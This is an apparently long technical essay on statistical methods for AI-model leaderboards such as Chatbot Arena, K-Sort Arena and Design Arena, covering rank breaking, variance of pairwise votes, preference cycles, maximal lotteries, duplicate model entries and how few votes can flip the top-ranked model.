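| Pairs kept from each ranking | A's share of recorded comparisons with C |
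|---|---|
| All pairs | 80% |
| First place against each of the others | 80% |
| Neighbours only | 73% |
| First against last only | 89% |

Keeping only the comparisons between neighbours understates A's lead over C, even though A over B and B over C together imply the whole order, because it drops A's wins over C when A is first and C is last. Keeping only first against last overstates the lead, because it leaves out the rankings in which A and C finished close together. More rankings would not correct either error.

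*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) proves that full breaking, which keeps every pair, and top-k breaking are both consistent under the Plackett-Luce model, while comparing only neighbouring positions is consistent only if all the strengths are equal. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) proves the general rule that a breaking is consistent if and only if each position compared with any position below it is compared with every position below it. A top-three ranking meets this condition because the rater has placed each of the top three above everything that follows.

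Those proofs covered a method that matches counts of pairwise wins. In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, Zhao and Xia (2018) proved the same rule for likelihood fits, the kind arenas use. They also allowed the weight to vary between positions, as long as all comparisons between one position and those below it have the same weight.

Asking people for their favourites without an order breaks the rule. Suppose raters mark their two favourites among the same three outputs, and the organiser counts each favourite as beating the third. A then wins 85% of its recorded comparisons with C, above the true 80%. To avoid this bias, Khetan and Oh find each item whose exact position is known and compare it only with the items ranked below it. In their example of a partly ordered set of six items, the naive method extracts 13 pairs and their consistent method keeps 6.

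When a ranking is split into pairs, Khetan and Oh recommend weighting each comparison by 1/(K - position), where K is the number of outputs ranked and position is the rank of the preferred output. For a top-three ranking of six outputs, the first choice's five comparisons each count for one-fifth, the second choice's four for one-quarter, and the third choice's three for one-third, so each choice has the same total weight. In simulations of rankings of top choices, these weights were as accurate as a direct Plackett-Luce fit, while equal weights were less accurate. The direct fit is also quick to compute for such rankings, so an organiser gains little by splitting them into pairs unless the software accepts only pairs.

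Top-k breaking can fail if people do not follow the Plackett-Luce model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that when the noise is normally distributed, full breaking is the only consistent choice. A top-three ranking of four outputs still works, because it gives the order of every pair. With five or more outputs, some error would remain however many rankings the organiser collected, although the theorem does not give its size.

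Some evidence from real rankings suggests that the Plackett-Luce model can fit poorly. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The methods performed differently than on simulated data, which the researchers attributed mainly to the model's poor fit to the sushi rankings. The model may fit people's rankings of AI outputs better or worse, so an organiser should check its predictions against rankings that were not used to fit it.

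### Why six pairs are not six votes

Suppose an image generator usually draws hands well but produces one picture of a hand with seven fingers. If that picture appears in a set of four, it may lose to all three others. Those three losses come from one picture and one person's judgement, whereas three separate battles would have used three different pictures and probably three different people. Some of the implied pairs also add no new judgement, because A over C follows once a ranking has placed A over B and B over C.

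This dependence does not necessarily bias the scores. Han and Xu proved that under the Plackett-Luce model the all-pairs fit is consistent, even though it treats the pairs as independent. The fitted strengths make each model's predicted average rank equal its observed average rank. With enough rankings, the observed averages approach their true values even if the wins and losses within each ranking are dependent.

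Treating the pairs in a full ranking as separate, independent votes makes the confidence intervals too narrow. If four models are equally strong, each is equally likely to beat zero, one, two or three rivals in a full ranking, so its number of wins has a variance of 1.25. In three independent battles, the variance would be only 0.75. The true variance is 1.67 times as large as the fit assumes, so the interval should be 1.29 times as wide.

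| Ranking, split into pairs | Margin if pairs are treated as separate votes | Correct margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking of four | ±10 points | ±13 points |
| Full ranking of six | ±10 points | ±15 points |
| Top three of six | ±10 points | ±16 points |

These figures are for equally strong models whose raters follow Plackett-Luce.

The simplest remedy is for the organiser to resample whole rankings in the bootstrap instead of individual pairs, so that all the pairs from one ranking stay together. If 200 people have each ranked 20 sets, the organiser should resample people rather than rankings, because each person's 20 rankings reflect the same tastes.

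An organiser can use a formula instead of resampling rankings. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a version of the sandwich variance that adds up the contributions of all the pairs in each ranking, then measures how much these totals vary between rankings. To allow for repeat raters, the organiser would also have to add up the totals from each person's rankings.

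Fitting the Plackett-Luce model directly to rankings avoids counting the pairs implied by each ranking as extra votes. Zhu and colleagues proved that, when the model's assumptions hold, the direct fit is also more precise in large samples than splitting rankings into pairs. The gain is small for short rankings. When the AI models are equally strong, splitting raises the variance of their scores by about 6% for full rankings of four outputs and 10% for full rankings of six.

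Ranking more positions also improves precision, but Han and Xu found that calculating the margins takes a lot of computation for long rankings. They did not use the full-ranking fit on races with 14 horses because 14 horses can finish in about 87 billion possible orders, compared with 24 for four outputs.

OpenAI encountered the dependence between pairs while building InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT trained to follow instructions. Its paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs. The company used these pairs to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. The reward model was meant to score individual answers during training, whereas an arena scores whole AI models.

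When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely and predicted new ones poorly. The same answer could appear in as many as eight pairs, so a single pass used it up to eight times. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their contributions. Averaging gave a ranking of nine answers the same total weight as a ranking of four, even though it contained six times as many pairs. Grouping the pairs also took less computation, since the reward model had to process each answer only once.

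### Two near-identical outputs in one set

Luce's choice axiom is easiest to test with near-duplicates. Suppose half of all raters prefer output A's style, half prefer output B's, and a third output, A2, is almost identical to A. Raters who prefer A's style rank A and A2 first and second in random order. Raters who prefer B's style rank B first and the other two below it in random order. In a direct battle, A and B would each get half the votes, so their scores should be equal.

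The result depends on what the organiser collects and how they fit it.

| Data and method | B's score compared with A's |
|---|---|
| Best of three | 120 points higher |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce fit | 43 points lower |
| Full rankings split into all pairs | Equal |

In the best-of-three vote, A and A2 split the same supporters, so each gets 25% and B gets 50%. The Plackett-Luce fit therefore makes B twice as strong as A. Full rankings also record second place, and whenever A or A2 comes first, the other comes second, ahead of B. The fit counts this as another independent defeat for B, although it reflects the same preference for A's style. These extra defeats more than cancel B's lead in first places.

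Splitting the full rankings into pairs gives the right answer here, because half the raters still put A above B and half put B above A. The direct fit is more precise when the axiom holds, but here it would give a wrong answer with a small margin of error.

Arenas do list closely related models, and the ten leading text models in September 2026 included Claude Opus 4.6 at two reasoning settings. Their outputs need not be nearly identical, but people who like one could well like the other. An organiser can check whether the axiom holds by comparing how often A finishes above B in sets with and without A2. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the axiom has failed. The organiser can also keep closely related models out of the same set. The problem cannot arise in a battle between two outputs, because there is no third option.

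### Sites that show four outputs

*K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a public site for ranking image and video generators. The site normally shows four outputs for one prompt. In "Best Mode" visitors pick the best output, and in "Rank Mode" they rank all four. Both modes allow ties. Visitors can write a prompt or draw one from a stock of 5,000.

K-Sort Arena keeps two numbers for each model, an estimate of its ability and the uncertainty of that estimate. After each vote it updates both using Bayes' rule, which combines the earlier values with the new result. Beating a rival raises a model's estimate, and raises it more if the win was surprising or the model's ability was still uncertain. The leaderboard shows the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a model starts low when it has few votes and can climb as it gets more.

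K-Sort Arena updates a model's score from a ranking of four by adding the effects of its results against the other three. It reduces the score's uncertainty in the same way, as if the three results were separate votes. Because they come from one ranking, the uncertainty is likely to shrink too quickly, and the leaderboard scores may be less conservative than the formula suggests.

In a simulation with 50 models whose true order was known, K-Sort Arena needed 716 comparisons to reach the right order and stay there, while an Elo system with random pairs needed 11,692, or 16.3 times as many. Most of that gain came from differences other than the number of outputs shown, since K-Sort Arena also tracked uncertainty and chose which models to compare, while the Elo system did neither. When Li and colleagues changed only the number of outputs, from two to four, the ranking settled in about half as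 many comparisons. Each comparison involved twice as many outputs, so a voter would have had to look at about the same number in total.

The baseline also makes the result look stronger. Chatbot Arena had stopped using vote-by-vote Elo updates in December 2023, and a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes would have been a harder test. The simulation does support one practical use, adding a model to an existing leaderboard. K-Sort Arena placed a new model among 50 established ones after about 30 comparisons by including it in every early set.

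Design Arena ranks four models using five two-way battles. According to DesignArena's *Methodology*, each battle adds one equally weighted vote to a Bradley-Terry fit. The site therefore doesn't have to decide which implied pairs to keep, because every vote it enters is a choice somebody made.

Some results leave two pairs unseen instead of one. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, A beats C and D beats B. C and D then have one win each, but they have already met. A tiebreaker between them would repeat that pair, and the visitor would never compare A with D or B with C. If the models were equally strong, this would happen in half of all tournaments.

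The five votes are also not independent. Each output appears in two or three battles, so one unusually good web page can win several votes from the same person. Design Arena would need to resample whole tournaments to get valid confidence intervals.

Contra, a platform where clients commission creative work, runs a similar contest with six battles among four models. In the example in Contra's *Methodology*, the visitor sees A against B twice and never sees A against C, although six battles are enough to show every pair once. The example also ranks C third and D fourth, although D must have beaten C in the first round to reach the winners' battle. Contra updates its scores with Elo after every battle, using a K-factor of 32, so the scores also depend on the order of the battles.

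### How many outputs to show

Li and colleagues count a best-of-four choice as three pairwise votes and a full ranking of four as six. Both figures are too high because the implied pairs overlap. If the models are equally strong and the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, choosing the best of m outputs provides as much information about the models' strengths as 2 × (1 - 1/m) independent pairwise votes, which is 1.5 votes for a best-of-four choice. A full ranking of four consists of a choice from four, a choice from three and a choice from two, so it is equivalent to 1.5 + 1.33 + 1, or about 3.8 votes.

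| Task | Pairs put in order | Equivalent independent votes | Equivalent votes per output viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pick the best of four | 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Rank the top three of four | 6 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| Rank the top three of six | 12 | 4.8 | 0.79 |
| Rank all six | 15 | 7.1 | 1.18 |

A rater who reads four essays provides a third more information by voting on two separate pairs than by picking only the best of the four. Ranking the top three provides nearly twice as much information as those two votes. Increasing the number of essays from four to six adds only about one vote's worth of information to a top-three ranking, for 50% more reading.

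The comparison changes when information is measured per click. Picking the best of four takes one click, the same as a pairwise vote, but provides 1.5 times the information. K-Sort Arena's full ranking takes four clicks and provides slightly less information per click than a pairwise vote. If visitors can take in four pictures almost instantly, "Best Mode" may be the better use of their time.

Images suit these formats because a viewer can see four on one screen and look back and forth between them. Li and colleagues base their design on this, but their simulations had no human viewers, so they could not test it. Video is harder to rank because a person can watch only one clip closely at a time.

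Four 500-word answers take about eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. By the end of the fourth, the rater may have forgotten what the first one got wrong and would have to reread it to check. A rater who tires of this may rank on length or layout, or order the last two arbitrarily. The figures in the table assume that raters judge each output as carefully in a set of four as in a pair.

Ranking can lose this advantage if raters become slightly less careful. Suppose one model wins 64% of careful pairwise votes against another, a lead of 100 points. If ranking four answers makes raters careless enough to reduce that to about 60%, the ranking provides no more information per answer read than pairwise votes do. Measuring how raters tire is therefore more useful for choosing a format than counting implied pairs.

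Zhu and colleagues cite advice that people should compare no more than seven options, because human memory and attention are limited. InstructGPT's contractors sometimes ranked nine, but they were paid and trained, and OpenAI could answer their questions. A public site depends on volunteers who can leave at any moment. For long answers, showing two at a time is safer unless a trial shows that visitors rank four with equal care. For still images, four is reasonable, and six gave little further gain in Li and colleagues' simulation.

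## What mathematics says a single ranking must leave out

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of decisive votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. If each pair has the same number of votes, every model wins half its battles, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. It then predicts that every pair is evenly matched, although none is. More votes would not help, because Bradley-Terry cannot represent a cycle.

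### When win rates form a loop

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a paper on what people's choices reveal about their values, states that one score per model can fit every win rate if and only if the leads around every loop of models add up to zero. In the cycle above, each lead is 70 points, so the leads from A to B to C and back to A add up to 210.

Bradley-Terry also does not guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner, which is voting theorists' term for a candidate that beats every rival head to head. Suppose A beats B and C in 60 of 100 votes each, while B beats C in 88 of 100. A has 120 wins and B has 128, so the fit puts B about 20 points ahead of A, even though most voters prefer A to B.

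A cycle can arise even when every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If voters who choose at random are added until they make up 40% of the total, each majority shrinks to 60%, as in the opening example. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which studies the preferences of language models themselves, lists two other explanations from voting theory: comparing options on several qualities at once, and random errors that are correlated between options.

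Real arena votes depart only slightly from the zero-sum condition. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* tested 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. It found that 4.2% of the variation in win rates, measured in squared log-odds, was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Votes simulated from an exact Bradley-Terry model gave 2.5% on average, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached the observed figure. However, no individual loop of three models was distinguishable from chance, and the evidence weakened when ties counted as half-wins. Using one score per model lost about 0.003 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by the result of an even match.

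The top place in a ranking may be more reliable than the full order. In an older set of Chatbot Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head, although the results as a whole did not fit a single order.

### Two populations with the same votes

A more serious loss can occur without any cycle. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues constructed two populations that rank six models very differently.

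| Population | Share of people | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | ABCDEF |
| Divided | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Mixed | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

In both populations, exactly 60% prefer the model with the earlier letter in each of the 15 pairs. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F in both cases.

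If each person tries the top three models on the leaderboard and keeps a favourite, everyone in the mixed population gets their first choice, because it is always A, B or C. In the divided population, those three are the models that 40% of people like least.

No formula can fix this using only the pairwise totals. They show how many people prefer A to B and how many prefer B to C, but not whether they are the same people. The two populations have identical totals, so any rule that uses only those totals must give the same answer for both.

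Linking two votes from each person would be enough to tell the two populations apart. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the mixed one only half of those who prefer A to B do. Ranking three outputs, one each from A, B and F, would also work, since F comes first for 40% of the divided population and for nobody in the mixed one. A top-three ranking of all six would show the two camps directly, because their lists would have no model in common. The organiser has to keep each ranking whole, because splitting the rankings into pairs and pooling the pairs gives the same 60% totals again.

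Haghtalab and colleagues assume that a person who prefers model A to model B does so on every prompt. Real voters would be harder to sort, because someone may like one model for code and another for letters. Outsiders also often cannot tell which votes came from the same person, because the 140,000-vote dataset that LMArena released in 2025 does not identify voters.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if each person ranks only k models, even an unlimited number of these rankings is not always enough to determine whether a list of k models meets a stricter standard, one that entitles larger groups of people to more places on the list.

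### A leaderboard that protects minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose judging a leaderboard by "local stability". A list of k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single outside model to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is one-third, so the list A, B, C fails in the divided population, where 40% prefer F to all three. A full ranking has to pass this test at every cutoff: top one, top two and so on.

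Putting F second would solve the problem, since everyone's favourite would be in the top two. But F loses 60% of its battles against every other model, so second place would no longer mean that a model usually beats those below it. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether readers use a leaderboard to find the model most people prefer or to choose a few models to try.

Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from the 2025 votes to see whether the problem could affect Arena. They fitted a ranking of the 20 leading models for each of 20 prompt categories, then generated users whose preferences clustered around those rankings. With tight clusters, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the test. With looser clusters, only the top five failed, and with very loose clusters, nothing failed. The two alternative methods they designed passed every time. The simulation treats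 each prompt category as a separate kind of person, which probably exaggerates the divisions between users, since the same visitor can ask about both code and poetry.

The alternatives also require more comparisons from each voter. In one simulated run, the method with the stronger mathematical guarantee required 24 comparisons from the typical user and as many as 95 from some users. The other method required 5 from the typical user and as many as 45 from some. Chatbot Arena's early users averaged fewer than three conversations each.

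### Choosing a mixture instead of a ranking

A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins, on average, at least half the time against any opponent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea from voting theory to AI models.

The calculation starts with the margin for each pair of models, which is wins minus losses, divided by the number of votes. A 60% win rate gives a margin of 0.2. These margins set the payoffs in a game where two players each secretly name a model. A player who always names the same model may be easy to beat, so players can choose at random. The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities for choosing each model that does not lose on average to any model. One always exists, and a standard optimisation program can find it.

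In the opening cycle, the lottery gives each model a one-third chance. Against A, the lottery ties when it picks A, loses by 0.2 when it picks B and wins by 0.2 when it picks C, so on average it breaks even. If one model beats every other, the lottery gives that model a 100% chance. In the earlier example where Bradley-Terry ranked B first, the lottery would pick A.

The lottery can also change abruptly. Khalaf and colleagues describe an English-speaking group in which model 1 wins 80% of votes against each of models 2 and 3, and model 2 wins 80% against model 3. In a Spanish-speaking group, the three models form a cycle in which each beats the next with 80% of votes. The lottery for the combined population depends on which group is larger.

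| English share of the population | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |

The same change would move Bradley-Terry scores by only a few points and leave their order intact.

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is a "robust" lottery, which makes the result for the worst-served group as good as possible. They tested it on 37,109 Arena votes from April to July 2025, covering 23 models and prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The standard lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most cautious robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes left out of the calculation, robust lotteries did better in the worst-served language groups and slightly worse in the best-served ones.

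The held-out result is better evidence than the paper's examples of languages disagreeing about particular pairs. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, voters preferred Opus on English prompts and Gemini on prompts in the other three languages. But that pair had only 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese, and it was the most divided of 253 pairs. A model that truly wins 60% of the time will lose a ten-vote contest outright about one time in six, so chance alone would produce many such reversals.

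A lottery is also much harder to read than a ranking. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 100%, the other 22 models all get zero, whether they narrowly lost to it or lost to everyone. A weight of 30% doesn't mean that a model wins 30% of its battles, or that it is better than one with 20%. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly provide a leaderboard. The method suits a company that can send requests to several models, especially since the calculation can include a cost limit, but a person choosing one subscription would learn little from it.

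### Near-copies in the pool

Developers often enter several versions of one model. This can affect the scores even when voters see only two outputs at a time, because a model's score depends on which opponents are in the pool.

If we add an exact copy of C to the opening cycle, B has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to. With equal votes for every pair, the fitted ratings put B about 35 points above A, even though voters' preferences haven't changed and A still beats B 60% of the time. A maximal lottery would split C's one-third probability between the two copies and leave A's and B's probabilities unchanged.

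If Bradley-Terry described every pair exactly, the extra copy would not shift the other scores in this way, but real votes between related models depart from it. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.14 million decisive votes from Chatbot Arena and found that the stronger of two closely related models wins more often than their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, a lead of 105 points, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%, a lead of 73 points.

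When two versions of the same model were compared, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted, so an expected 70% win rate became 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks, so voters decide on the few details that differ.

Correcting for this moved the average model on the leaderboard by only 2.2 points, and no model by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The error matters most to developers comparing a new version of a model with the old one, and they would learn more from direct votes between the two.

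### Extra copies as extra chances

A developer can benefit from entering copies of its model even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Each copy is scored on its own votes, so the scores differ by chance, and the developer can advertise the highest one. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

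*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that a copy helps whenever a model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning and the pool and number of votes are large enough. In the paper's simulations, which treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, and for models whose scores were close to many others.

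Maximal lotteries do not remove this advantage, because their clone-proof property applies only to copies with identical results. Two copies with separate votes will have slightly different results, and the one with luckier votes might beat every rival.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that requires each developer to rank its own models. The organiser then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer ranks copy X above copy Y, and the votes give X 1,500 points and Y 1,506. The organiser lowers Y's score to 1,500. Because Y can never score higher than X, the developer gains almost nothing by entering Y.

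If a developer ranks its own models in the wrong order, a good model can end up rated too low. Hays and colleagues therefore offer a version of their rule that ignores the developer's order when two models' confidence intervals do not overlap. The rule addresses luck, but not the shift in the A, B and C example, which comes from preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot represent.

### How well one score predicts

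Bakshi and colleagues tested how well Bradley-Terry, extended to allow for ties, predicted votes left out of the fit. They measured this with log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, where lower is better. Assigning one-third each to a win, a loss and a tie would score 1.099. Bradley-Terry scored about 1.05, roughly equivalent to assigning the actual outcome a 35% probability every time.

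A single vote is therefore very hard to predict from the names of the two models, and one score per model captures almost all the information those names provide about it. Formulas that gave each model several extra numbers, including one that can represent cycles, reduced the loss by at most 0.0002 per vote and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of models that were not in the data used to fit them. Adding information about which models were related reduced the loss more, by about 0.001, but nearly all of that improvement came from predicting ties.

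This strongly supports using a single score to summarize pairwise results. But it is not evidence against opposed camps of voters, because the divided and mixed populations produce the same pairwise results, so any formula based on model names would predict both equally well.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) draws a much harsher conclusion from about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. It reports that 72% of decisive votes are canceled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models, and that the overall ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of votes. Neither figure shows that the ranking is wrong. If voters split 64 to 36 on every pair, the 36% in the minority would cancel another 36%, making 72% in total, and a correct forecast would give the favored model only a 64% chance.

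Moondra and colleagues also found that five rankings, drawn from different groups of votes, "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicted it well, which means picking the ranking after seeing the result. By that standard, a confident ranking and its reverse would cover nearly every vote. Some of the groups may have had as few as 50 votes to rank up to 52 models, which can produce large gaps by chance. Language may well matter, but predicting new votes with a ranking chosen in advance would be a fairer test.

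A simpler way to handle known differences is to publish a separate score for each category of prompt, as Arena does. Each list remains easy to read, and a programmer can ignore the votes on poetry. But each score is less precise because it uses fewer votes. Chinese prompts supplied 7% of the votes in Khalaf and colleagues' data, so a ranking based on them alone would have confidence intervals nearly four times as wide. Categories also separate only the differences that somebody has thought to label. If the voters who prefer A and those who prefer F both ask about code, the coding leaderboard will not show their disagreement any more than the overall one does.

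## How stable are rankings when the votes are re-analysed?

Dividing votes by language or topic leaves fewer for each ranking, and small leads take many votes to confirm. Several researchers have re-analysed existing votes to see how much a ranking depends on them. They recalculate the ranking with some votes removed or reversed, in a different order, or with a different formula. Because these studies involve no new votes, they can show how much a ranking changes under re-analysis, but not whether the voters judged well.

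### How many votes a small lead needs

Suppose model A truly wins 52% of decisive votes against model B, and an organiser wants to tell this from an even match. The organiser accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal models (95% confidence) and a 20% risk of missing the real one (80% power). The number of direct votes needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × m²)

Here the margin m, the distance of the win rate from 50%, is 0.02. The top of the fraction is about 7.85 and the bottom is 0.0016, so n is about 4,900.

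The formula comes from the standard error of a win rate near 50%, which is 0.5 divided by the square root of n. A result counts as a difference only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, and the extra 0.84 limits the chance of missing a real difference to one in five. With only 2,400 votes, a true win rate of 52% would be right at that threshold, and the organiser would miss the difference half the time. The 2,000 votes mentioned earlier for a 15-point gap are also a bare minimum, with the same chance of a miss.

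| True win rate | Lead in points | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 196 | 263 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. A leaderboard can also use votes against shared opponents, but these are less efficient than direct battles between A and B. Even if the opponents' scores were already known exactly and every battle was close, A and B would each need about 9,800 votes to establish the 52%, which is four times as many battles in total as a direct comparison needs. Those battles also help to rank the opponents.

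In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) applied the formula at 90% power to real votes. The votes covered the 34 pairs of models in a Chatbot Arena dataset that had at least 200 decisive votes, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of 80 fixed questions with answers judged mostly by graduate students.

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median win rate of the stronger model | 82% | 79% |
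| Votes needed at that win rate | 26 | 32 |
| Pairs at 60% or closer | 6 of 34 | 3 of 15 |
| Votes needed for a typical close pair | 506 | 1,878 |

The median pair in these figures needs only a few dozen votes, so most comparisons do not have small margins, contrary to Lee's abstract. The problem is with the close pairs, which are the ones people look up, such as the leading models on Arena's text leaderboard.

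Lee offers only weak evidence that curated questions like MT-Bench's make differences easier to detect. The argument is that results varied 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena, but prompts there hardly ever repeat, and with one vote per prompt nobody can separate differences between prompts from differences between voters. The MT-Bench margins in the table are also no larger.

Lee more usefully warns that failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equal. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the lead, which then goes into the formula. A pilot of that size is too imprecise for close models. If A wins 28 of 50 votes, or 56%, the formula gives a requirement of 731 votes, but the margin of error is 14 percentage points. A's true win rate could be 70%, which would require 66 votes, or the models could be even. An organiser would do better to choose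 the smallest lead worth detecting and calculate the number of votes from that.

### Finding the votes that matter most

Some votes affect the scores more than others. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They could not try every set, because 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone.

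Huang and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model once and estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models. The estimate depends on how surprising the result was, given the fitted scores, and on how strongly that battle affects the two models' scores. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the scores, which confirmed each reversal. The search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the ranking, so the reported counts are upper limits on the number of removals needed.

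On Chatbot Arena, two preview versions of GPT-4 held first and second place, and removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, swapped them. In both votes, the same version had lost to a much weaker model, once on a prompt about packaging Python code and once on a prompt about C++ projects for a student's CV. The paper is inconsistent about which version originally led, but the one that lost those votes must have been second, because removing a model's defeats can only help it.

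| Data | Results removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. But when AI models judged MT-Bench, it still took 1.67% of the votes to change the leader, so human expertise can't be the whole explanation. The basketball result also suggests that a ranking can be fragile without unreliable opinions, since game results aren't opinions.

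The closeness of the top models' scores explains much more of this sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues excluded every Chatbot Arena battle involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63.

The percentages also exaggerate the contrast with MT-Bench, which had only six models. The average MT-Bench model appears in a third of all votes, compared with about 3% for the average model in Chatbot Arena's pool of 64. Every vote that Huang and colleagues removed from Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the two models that changed places, so the relevant votes were a much smaller share of the total than in MT-Bench.

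### What two votes can and cannot show

If removing two votes can overturn a lead, the lead is tiny. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes and wins about 70% of them. Removing one defeat that had only a 10% chance of happening raises its score by about 0.15 points, so removing two can overturn a gap of at most about 0.3 points.

Huang and colleagues also deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, 100 times, and the same model stayed first in 77% of the runs. A random deletion of that size typically moves the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. The order changed in 23% of runs, so the gap itself must have been less than a tenth of its standard error. The two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, and their confidence intervals would have shown this. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 runs.

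Worst-case removal also differs from random error because it targets votes that favour one side. Suppose A beats B in 50,500 of 100,000 independent votes. The lead is more than three standard errors, so equally matched models would very rarely produce it. Yet removing 1,001 of A's wins, about 1% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes and the same win rate, the lead would be ten standard errors, but removing about 1% of the votes could still reverse it. ICML's abstract for a 2026 keynote of the same title makes the general point that this sensitivity does not disappear as data accumulate.

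The worst case matters when the voters differ from the people who will use the models. If 1% of A's and B's voters belonged to a group that always preferred A, the order would reverse in a workplace without that group. The influential votes weren't necessarily mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers in the two Chatbot Arena votes, and it chose GPT-4's answer both times, but a search for upsets will find votes that most judges would disagree with.

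Ranking by confidence intervals only partly makes rankings more stable, because whether two intervals overlap can also depend on a few votes. Under the older rule, which let models with overlapping intervals share a rank, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to bring another model into the top group on Chatbot Arena.

### Removing, adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to added and reversed votes, using five datasets on AI models and two on sport. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, 3 reversals, 5 removals or 9 additions changed the leader. On MT-Bench, changing the leader took 46 reversals or 92 removals, and adding votes did not change it within the limit of 5% of the dataset. Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the opponent, so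 one reversal can have the same effect as two removals.

Their counts are not exact measures of stability, because Huang and colleagues needed only 2 removals rather than 5 on Chatbot Arena, and 18 rather than 179 on WebDev Arena.

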